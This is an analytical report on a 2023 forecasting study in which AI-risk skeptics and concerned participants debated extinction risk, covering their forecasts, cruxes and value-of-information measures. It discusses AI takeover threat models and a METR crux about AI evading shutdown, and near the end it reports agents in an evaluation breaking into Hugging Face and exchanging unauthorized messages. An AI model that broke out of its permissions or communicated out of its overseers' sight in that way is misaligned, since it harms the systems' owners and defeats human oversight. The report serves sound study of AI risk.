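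The 11 skeptics had all taken part in the tournament and put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organizers expected each of them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. The organizers began their search for concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. For both groups, they looked for people who would collaborate well.

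The skeptics had therefore already taken part in the tournament's discussions and were still not very worried. Their response to another eight weeks of argument is weak evidence of how a skeptic who had never heard the case for concern would respond.

Participants earned an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, partly because the skeptics had extra tasks. The organizers asked them to read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other texts on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The concerned participants had no assigned reading from skeptics and no comparable sessions.

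This made the study a fairly strong test of Alexander's suggestion and a weaker test of the opposite suggestion, that AI safety researchers spend too much time with people who share their views. Someone who suspects this could reasonably ask what would have happened if the concerned group had spent 80 hours on the skeptics' best writing.

Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when it became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls.

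The main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. By this definition, a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of AI systems would not count.

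### What happened to the forecasts

| Group | When | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group changed its forecasts. At the end, the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the skeptics' median. The two groups' final forecasts did not overlap. The highest among the skeptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

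The skeptics' median forecast rose slightly, but their mean fell. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another raised a forecast only to correct a typing error.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to policy responses to AI. GPT-4 had appeared shortly before the study began, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. The other two went from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. These three changes account for about three-quarters of the fall in the concerned group's mean forecast.

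Of the remaining three, one had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared. Another now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe as the study defined it. The third gave no explanation.

So most of the convergence seems to have come from the news. To measure how much, the institute could have asked a comparison group of similar people for forecasts in April and again in May, without any discussion in between, and subtracted their change from the participants' change. Without such a group, and with only 11 people on each side, the study can't rule out a small effect of discussion in either direction. But it makes a large effect unlikely, at least for people like the participants.

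After reading that both experts and superforecasters in the tournament gave much lower estimates than his, Alexander cut his own from 33% to between 20% and 25%. This was a larger drop than the concerned group's median showed after eight weeks of talking to skeptics. He moved because of who disagreed with him, but wrote that hearing their arguments made the disagreement harder to take seriously. He is only one person describing his own thinking, but his account suggests that explaining the reasons for a view may sometimes make its holders less persuasive.

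### Could each side state the other's case?

After the project, the researchers asked all participants for the three best arguments each side had made, then sorted the answers into themes. The table paraphrases these themes, with a dash where the researchers list no match. A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. Instrumental convergence is the idea, familiar from Field's survey, that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to seek power.

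| Case | In its holders' account | In the other side's account |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Extinction by 2100 needs many things to go wrong in a short time | Extinction needs several things to go wrong, many of them unprecedented |
| Low risk | Killing everyone is hard | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people is not |
| Low risk | Theory deserves limited weight without real examples | The case for risk is mostly theoretical |
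| Low risk | People will probably solve alignment and control | People have controlled other dangerous technologies |
| Low risk | There is too little evidence that AI systems will want to harm large numbers of people | – |
| Low risk | 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction | – |
| High risk | Survival needs many things to go right | – |
| High risk | Base rates are hard to apply to transformative technology | Base rates are hard to apply to unprecedented situations |
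| High risk | Progress is fast and on a steep path | Progress has been fast, often faster than people predicted |
| High risk | Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
| High risk | Nobody knows how to solve alignment | Alignment is technically difficult |
| High risk | Short-term incentives may make AI companies careless | Incentives may make developers less cautious |
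| High risk | – | Powerful technology that people understand poorly is inherently risky |

The accounts match on four of the skeptics' six themes and five of the concerned group's six. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that each group understood the other's views well. They consider misunderstanding unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement, and they describe their evidence as moderate.

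The skeptics' account in the table leaves out the claim that survival needs many things to go right, which mirrors their own leading argument. Ten steps that are each 80% likely, assuming the earlier steps have happened, have only about an 11% chance of all happening. The same arithmetic makes extinction look unlikely to a skeptic who breaks it into steps and survival look unlikely to a concerned person who does the same. The two disagree about which outcome to expect if nothing special happens, and a skeptic who overlooks the concerned side's version of the argument may not realize this. However, the researchers illustrate the claim about survival with a remark from only one concerned participant, so it may not have been prominent in the discussion.

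The concerned group's account has no theme about timing, although one of the largest differences between the groups was that the skeptics expected AI to take much longer to become dangerous. This omission is partly due to how the researchers sorted the answers. Two concerned participants mentioned related doubts about explosive economic growth. Another wrote that killing everyone would probably require an AI that actively wanted to do it, which comes close to the skeptics' point about motives.

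The skeptics also named the argument that people should be very cautious about extremely dangerous scenarios, even unlikely ones, much more often than the concerned group did. A skeptic can accept this argument, while someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% doesn't need it because they don't consider catastrophe especially unlikely. The survey asked for the "best" arguments, not the ones the other side relied on most, so the skeptics may have picked the one they found most convincing.

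Some answers might have revealed their writers' real views. A skeptic whom the researchers call Flint summarized part of the concerned case by writing that a "super-sentient" AI is a significant risk in itself. The core argument for concern doesn't depend on sentience, and a judge from the concerned group would probably have noticed the word.

### Compared with a blind test

An ideological Turing test would have been stricter. In the institute's survey, the researchers, rather than blinded judges from each camp, decided whether the summaries matched. They also compared groups rather than individuals, and eleven people who each name three arguments can easily cover most of a case even if none of them could explain all of it. Finally, the survey asked people to name the arguments, which is easier than predicting what someone who holds the view would say about an unfamiliar case. Shapira, for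 example, knew most of Hanson's arguments but still failed to predict some of his answers.

The institute had most of the material for a proper ideological Turing test. Everyone had answered the same question about both sides, so each case had 11 sincere answers and 11 from opponents. The organizers could have asked other skeptics and other concerned people to identify which were which. The sample would have been small, and after eight weeks the participants might have passed by repeating phrases from the forum. But a failure would have shown that people can spend 80 hours on a dispute and still misstate the other side's case in ways its supporters notice.

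The researchers did not directly ask participants during the project whether the other side understood them. This question is close to Rapoport's first rule, and they could easily have asked it on the calls, right after each person heard an opponent summarize their view.

The researchers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants added that the other group misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong. These ratings are a poor measure of how accurately each group understood the other, since a person can enjoy talking to someone who has misunderstood them.

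Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that some misunderstanding may have remained, and that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer to reach. Even so, Alexander's explanation looks weak for these 11 skeptics. They had read the case for AI risk, questioned its advocates and could name most of its main arguments, yet their median forecast was still close to one in a thousand. His explanation could still be right for the many skeptics who have done none of this.

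### Longer periods and broader harms

The groups' answers were much closer when the researchers asked about other outcomes and later dates. A participant suggested the survey on long-term outcomes, which was not part of the original plan.

| Question | Skeptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
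| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI has displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Both groups thought it would very likely arrive this century, so these skeptics did not expect AI progress to stall.

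Three outcomes counted as severe harms. The first was human extinction that an AI intended, caused by accident or helped people bring about. The second was misaligned AI halving the population. The third was average well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The two groups' forecasts on this question were only ten percentage points apart. The concerned participants placed most of their probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. If a skeptic spread a 30% probability perfectly evenly over that period, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100.

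This question covers both a longer period and a wider range of harms than the main one. The question about 60% of humanity helps to separate these two changes, because it keeps the 2100 deadline but counts disasters that leave many survivors. The gap on that question was 31 points, so the longer period probably explains much of the difference in results. This isn't certain, because the 60% question leaves out futures in which people survive but live badly.

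Forecasts over a thousand years deserve little trust as predictions, and many participants in both groups said their long-range forecasts were uncertain. Most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. The thousand-year figures are more useful as a description of what participants believe. Because the study sorted people by their forecasts for this century, someone could count as a skeptic and still think AI will quite possibly go very badly for humanity.

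The 405-year difference over when AI will displace humans is harder to interpret. Participants estimated when AI's power over people would match or exceed the power people had over other species in 2023. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether this would include cases where people defer to AI advisers that serve their interests well, or gradually enhance themselves until they become AIs. Two participants with the same expectations could give very different dates if one counted such cases and the other didn't. The reader would have preferred a question about capability, such as when AI systems will be as far ahead of today's humans as humans are ahead of field mice.

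Another puzzle is that the skeptics expected powerful AI by 2100 but not the displacement of humans until 2450. Some argued that an AI would need strong physical as well as cognitive abilities to do severe damage, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people even after AI could do most cognitive work. These arguments explain some delay, but perhaps not 350 years. The institute lists this as a question for further research.

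Rosenberg and colleagues identify four differences that seem to drive the disagreement about this century:

1. How long it will take before AI systems far exceed humans in every relevant domain.
2. How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
3. Whether killing every living person would remain difficult even for an advanced AI.
4. How well society will respond to the danger.

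The first three correspond roughly to steps in the core argument, about capability, unintended goals and the power to act on them. The fourth changed the views of concerned participants during the study, when governments responded to AI more seriously than those participants had expected.

Many of the skeptics regarded even their own forecasts as worryingly high. One thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, since both are far too high. Someone who believes this could support the precautions that the concerned group wants without first settling which number is right. But this was one participant's view, and "the same response" could mean anything from more research to a halt in AI development.

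### Differences that go beyond AI

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the dispute is partly about how to think about the future in general. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. On this view, the sudden extinction of humanity would be extraordinary, and a forecaster needs strong evidence before giving it more than a tiny probability. The concerned group started from the history of other species. Many large mammals died out when humans reached new continents, so the arrival of something more intelligent than humans looks dangerous from the outset.

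A forecaster can give some weight to more than one of these starting points. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the comparison with other species is the right one, and that the risk of catastrophe by 2100 would then be 30%. The total risk is then at least 3%, about 25 times the skeptics' median of 0.12%. To stay at 0.12%, the forecaster would have to give the comparison no more than a 0.4% chance of being right. One concerned participant made a similar point without the arithmetic, arguing that people should at least avoid extreme confidence when different comparisons suggest different starting points.

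Skeptics can reply that the comparison is a bad one because people design AI systems, whereas mammoths did not design humans. They can also dispute the 30% figure, since most species have so far survived the arrival of humans. The participant who lowered a forecast after looking into the record of such extinctions evidently found it less alarming than expected. So even this very general disagreement includes a question that people can investigate.

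The second difference is that the concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help much in forecasting. One skeptic compared AI catastrophe scenarios to fears about the Y2K bug. Past experience supports some of this caution, because an argument with many steps can fail at any of them. But when a situation has no close precedent, a forecaster who sets theory aside has to use a base rate, and choosing one requires theory. The skeptics did say that real demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities would change their views, which became important in the search for cruxes.

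The study covered only AI, so it is still a guess whether these attitudes extend to other subjects. The groups also differed in occupation. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, who have built their reputations on short-range questions where base rates often work well, while all the concerned participants were domain experts. The preference for base rates may therefore come from professional habit and have little to do with skepticism about AI. The institute could test this by recruiting superforecasters who are worried about AI, such as McCluskey, and AI researchers who aren't, and seeing whether attitudes to theory correlate with occupation or with forecasts of AI risk.

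The Forecasting Research Institute also noticed possible differences in personality. The skeptics spent longer on each question, met deadlines more often and communicated more by email, which might mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers of the report thought the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. Nobody gave the participants a personality test, and paid forecasters may treat a forecasting project more like a job. Even if the differences are real, neither trait shows whose forecast is better.

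### The tournament's short-range record

If no catastrophe happens by 2100, the skeptics' 0.12% will have been a better forecast than the concerned group's 20%, but the evidence will favor the skeptics by only 0.9988/0.80, or about 1.25 to 1. It will be weak evidence because the concerned group also thought this outcome more likely than catastrophe, by four to one. Short-range questions allow an earlier, though indirect, comparison of the forecasters.

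The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, reports the tournament's first results. By the middle of that year, 38 questions had known answers, including four about how well AI systems would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

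| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Their median date for an Olympiad gold medal was 2035, against 2030 for the experts. This supports the concerned participants' complaint that people who rely on past patterns have underestimated AI. But the same general advances in AI improved performance on all four outcomes, so they are better treated as one large surprise than as four separate ones.

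The superforecasters did better on some other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

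Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules work best on those questions. An AI catastrophe would be a break with the past, so success on these questions is weak evidence that someone could foresee one.

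The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-range risks, and found that they did not. The correlations between short-range accuracy and forecasts of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither skeptics nor concerned people can claim that the best forecasters in the tournament were more likely to agree with them about AI.

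This measure of skill doesn't distinguish the two sides, but that doesn't mean they are equally likely to be right. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and none tested whether AI systems would acquire dangerous goals or how well people would control them. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is more relevant, but it bears mainly on how fast AI will advance. The skeptics in the 2023 study already expected powerful AI by 2100, so faster progress would give them less reason to change their minds than it would give someone who had expected AI to stall. It should count more against their belief that AI will need centuries to displace humans.

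Another group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he does, the evidence will favor the experts' view of the pace of AI by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' view by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1.

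## Cruxes: questions whose answers would change minds

The skeptics and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study barely changed their forecasts in eight weeks of discussion. They spent much of that time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers might change their minds later.

In a double crux, two people's views turn on the same question. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills at workshops, developed a procedure for finding one, which its originators set out in Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux* (2017). Suppose one person believes a statement A and another rejects it. They look for a second statement, B, with three properties:

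1. The first person believes B and the second doesn't.
2. The first person would give up A on learning that B is false.
3. The second person would accept A on learning that B is true.

Sabien's example is a dispute over school uniforms. One person supports them because they believe uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes, and the other calls this wishful thinking. If both positions depend on this point, the two can stop arguing about uniforms and find out how students in uniform treat one another.

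The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement, which may be only a difference in confidence.
2. Define the terms and choose a specific case.
3. List cruxes separately and compare them, or search together by asking what would make each person stop believing their claim.
4. Imagine B turning out true and then false, and check whether each answer would really change anyone's mind about A.
5. Repeat, if necessary with B in place of A, until there is something to research or test.

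Sabien counts finding B as progress even before anyone knows whether B is true, because the two people now agree on what their dispute depends on.

One commenter on *Double Crux* pointed out that the crux, B, is logically equivalent to the disputed claim, A, and asked how B could then explain anything. But the equivalence holds only for the two people disagreeing, given everything else they believe, and B may be much easier to check. Another commenter asked what happens when people have different standards of evidence, and expected the search for cruxes to lead every disagreement back to those standards. This is a serious problem for the AI risk debate, because skeptics often distrust theoretical arguments that concerned people find convincing.

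A third reader suspected that the technique works mainly because it gives people something to do other than try to win. Settling that would require a comparison with ordinary friendly discussion, but the post and its comments contain only personal experience. A group in Chicago reported moderate success, though most of its conversations broke down after the first exercise. In the center's handbook, Sabien labels the technique "preliminary/tentative".

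### Measuring a crux

Sabien's definition is all or nothing, but forecasters hold their beliefs as probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measured how much a question matters, taking into account how likely each answer is. They call the main question U, which here is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a possible crux C. Value of information (VOI) is the amount by which one person should expect the answer to C to change their forecast of U:

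VOI = P(C) · D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) · D(P(U|not C), P(U))

P(U|C) is the person's forecast of U if C happens. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

D(p, q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms are to base 10. Take a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast will rise to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent, because averaging the two later forecasts gives back the original one:

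0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

The divergence is 0.0536 for the fall from 25% to 6.2% and 0.0025 for the rise from 25% to 29.7%. The value of information is therefore 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127.

The most informative question possible would be U itself. Learning its answer would be worth 0.244 to this person, so the crux provides about 5.2% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues usually report this percentage as well, because someone who is nearly certain has little left to learn. They chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But the formula alone gives the second change almost nine times the value of the first. The first ranks higher only when each value is divided by its own maximum.

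Value of discrimination (VOD) is the amount by which the answer should be expected to narrow the gap between two people. If their forecasts are a and b, their disagreement is G = D(a, b) + D(b, a), and

VOD = G now − [w · G if C happens + (1 − w) · G if it doesn't]

Here w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. C is a "convergent" crux if the result is positive, which means that the two people should end up closer together, and a "divergent" one if it is negative.

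In an example from the study, Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and puts the chance of doom at 60%. Bob gives both a 1% chance. If AGI arrives, both will put the chance of doom at 60%. If it doesn't, Alice will stay at 60% and Bob will drop to 0.4%. Their disagreement, now 1.28, would fall to zero in the first case and rise to 1.53 in the second. Their compromise probability for AGI is 50%, so the expected disagreement is about 0.77. The value of discrimination is therefore about 0.5, which makes the arrival of AGI an excellent crux for this pair.

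### What 250 ideas produced

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the researchers turned about 11 of the best into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Participants spent about an hour on each of four more questions, some refined from earlier ones. They estimated the chance of each event and the chance of existential catastrophe if the event happened. The researchers then calculated each person's forecast of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

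The table shows how informative the median member of each group would find some of the leading questions, as a share of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| METR or a similar group finds dangerous autonomous abilities in AI | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Top superforecasters give a chance above 90% that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
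| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0% | 2.04% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% |

Individuals did better with their own best questions, which provided 5.29% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.53% for the median skeptic. But the best question differed from person to person, so no question with a 2030 deadline did that well for a whole group.

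Six questions had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release. Another was whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence. Both groups considered the idea important, but one participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said everything depended on who judged them. A question can fail as a crux because of its wording even when its subject matters to both sides.

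The most informative question for the concerned group was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean, and the question was one of the strongest divergent cruxes. Ten of the 22 would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried and four would not change their forecasts. Some thought that rapid growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of danger to come.

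With only 11 people in each group, much of the ranking is noise. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the participants, the skeptics' top question beat each of the others only about 75% of the time. The time allowed for answering may also have affected the results. One question, about two AI-caused disasters of increasing size, was asked in a quick and an in-depth version. If the disasters happened, the concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe would be 37% according to the quick answers, but 17% according to the in-depth ones.

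### Why the two sides had different cruxes

Many skeptics doubted that an AI could kill everyone in a short time, so they would learn a lot from advances in lethal technology. They also doubted that AI systems would seek power by default, so they wanted to know whether developers would have to shut down a system for doing so. The concerned group's main uncertainty was whether anyone could solve alignment. Both groups put the chance of a theoretical solution by 2030 at 5%. If one appeared, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would stay at 0.1%. A solution would do little to change the forecast of a skeptic who already expected engineers to keep AI under control.

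Rosenberg and colleagues say that the groups' top cruxes don't overlap, apart from the interest each had in its own peers. This is true of their top-five lists, which rank questions by raw value of information. But the METR question comes second for the skeptics when value of information is measured as a share of the maximum, so the groups had a little more in common than those lists suggest.

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like them would change their minds. The researchers suggest that participants might defer to their peers for social reasons. But they think participants more likely reason that if people they trust have changed their minds by 2030, some surprising evidence must have appeared. If so, the crux is sensible but not very useful, because it leaves open what that evidence would be. It also can't start a change of opinion,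 since something else has to persuade somebody in the group first.

Trust between the two groups was limited. The concerned group would learn something if superforecasters changed their minds, but the median skeptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers did. One skeptic in the study, called Gus, explained that those researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and that his response would depend on why they had changed their minds.

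Learning whether alignment researchers halve their risk estimates would be expected to widen the gap between the concerned and skeptical groups. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30%, which would fall to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley gave the halving a 20% chance and Claire gave it 1%, so both thought it much more likely that the researchers wouldn't halve their estimates, in which case Riley's estimate would move further from Claire's.

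### The METR question

The best convergent crux concerned METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. It was called ARC Evals at the time. The question was whether, by December 31, 2030, METR's project "or a project with similar objectives" would "conclude that state-of-the-art AI models have the ability to" do three things:

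1. "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication"
2. "effectively acquire resources"
3. "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'"

The evaluators would have to observe these abilities in real conditions or a close simulation, and they would decide by their own standards what counted as effective. If they disagreed, a panel would try to establish what most of them believed.

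One of the two versions of this question was the best convergent crux with a 2030 deadline for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. No other question was the best for more than seven pairs.

The researchers illustrate its effect with the median pair, a skeptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
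| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if METR doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Their compromise probability for the finding is about 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected gap of 21.48 points after the answer, a reduction of 5.35%. They took that percentage from the logarithmic measure and applied it to a gap measured in percentage points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points. Either way, the best shared question in the study would narrow a 23-point disagreement by only about one point on average.

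Even that point of expected convergence depends on whose forecast of METR's findings is right. If Yael's 31.5% is correct, the expected gap is 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2, or 22.7 points, the same as now. If Blake's 15% is correct, it is 20.9 points. The convergence comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's view that METR will probably find nothing. Sabien's first property matters because two people who agree on how likely B is have no reason to expect that the answer will bring them closer.

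Both members of the pair would become more worried if METR found the abilities and less worried if it didn't, but Yael's forecast would move much further. For the groups as a whole, most of the expected convergence likewise comes from concerned participants becoming less worried after years without such a finding. The median skeptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the abilities, but the median skeptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

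Some concerned participants would react in the opposite way from Yael. One said it would be reassuring if evaluators were good enough to reveal such behavior by 2030. James, a skeptic, doubted that a finding would mean much, because the systems might barely have the abilities, might never use them outside a test, and might prompt people to build better safeguards.

The wording leaves room for this kind of disagreement. A reader of the study's summary on LessWrong could not tell what evading deactivation required. It might mean a system keeping copies of itself running with several commercial cloud providers, so that others take over when one is shut down. Or it might mean breaking into secured private computing clusters, which the reader thought far harder for the most advanced models because they need specialized hardware. A participant called Wesley complained during the study that his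 forecast varied massively with what counted as resisting shutdown. If METR announced a positive finding, a skeptic could say it had found only the easier ability, while a concerned person could treat it as evidence of the harder one.

### Developments since the study

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had taken part and had exchanged messages without authorization. The skeptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them more than theory, and this was a real incident in which Hugging Face was the victim.

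The incident does not by itself answer the METR question, however, which requires evaluators to conclude that AI systems have all three abilities. A system might be able to break into a company's computers but unable to sustain copies of itself or survive an attempt to shut it down. People could also interpret the incident in either of the ways participants interpreted a positive finding in 2023, as a sign of danger or as a warning early enough to be useful. Only new forecasts from the same 22 people would show whether the incident changed their minds.

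### Why one question is unlikely to settle the dispute

A double crux is hard to find because the core argument needs several premises. A concerned person might abandon the argument on learning that any one of them is false, but a skeptic who doubts three has no reason to accept the conclusion on learning that one of them is true. Suppose experiments showed that training often gives AI systems goals nobody intended. A skeptic who had doubted this might still think that such systems would be easy to contain and that killing everyone would be nearly impossible. So the same premise can be a crux for the concerned person without being one for the skeptic. Sabien anticipates something like this when he describes people who each have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient".

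Very low forecasts also limit the chance a forecaster can consistently give to a large increase. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later raising that forecast to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%, and at most a 1% chance to ever reaching 10%. A skeptic must therefore consider it very unlikely that anything will bring them close to the concerned group's view. During the study, one skeptic guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward, then realized that the forecast was probably too low already and multiplied it by ten.

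An unlikely event can still change minds if it happens. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags". One was a pair of AI-caused disasters, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage and the second at least ten times worse. In the in-depth answers, the median skeptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.3% after both disasters. That is 13 times the original forecast but still far below the concerned group's.

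Answering several questions might reduce the disagreement more than answering one. If ten cruxes each removed 5% of whatever disagreement remained, together they would remove about 40%. This is probably optimistic, because many of the questions concern the same developments and some would increase the disagreement. The researchers didn't ask for forecasts that assumed several events at once, so the study can't show how the answers would combine. Apart from the question about economic growth, it covered only events up to 2030, and either side could still be proved right in the 70 years after that.

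Two people can learn a lot without a shared crux if each says in advance what would change their own mind, and by how much. When one person can't find any cruxes, Sabien advises concentrating on the other's. It also seems possible to write better questions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, researchers interviewed 24 people, most of them experts on AI and existential risk, to develop questions about AI-caused extinction. Judging by eight superforecasters' answers, the resulting questions with a 2030 deadline were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But that comparison measured how much each forecaster would learn, and two people can both learn a lot from the answer to a question and end up disagreeing more.

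## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The pairs in the Forecasting Research Institute's study could name events on which their forecasts differed. In July 2025, a smaller group with opposed views of AI looked for strong disagreements about the next few years, found none, and instead wrote a statement about the views they shared.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027, the year in which AI systems go from fully automating coding to superintelligence. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and predicts that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. By contrast, *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet.

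The scenario's title was easy to misread. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their median dates were later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot when a forecast has a long tail. Someone might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will more likely than not come after 2030.

### How the statement came about

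The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, hosted the two-day workshop where the search took place. Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team attended, as did Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. Carlini later wrote a first draft of the statement, based on conversations there and elsewhere, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland joined Larsen in representing AI 2027 in the statement. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points of agreement. The magazine Asterisk published it on November 12, 2025.

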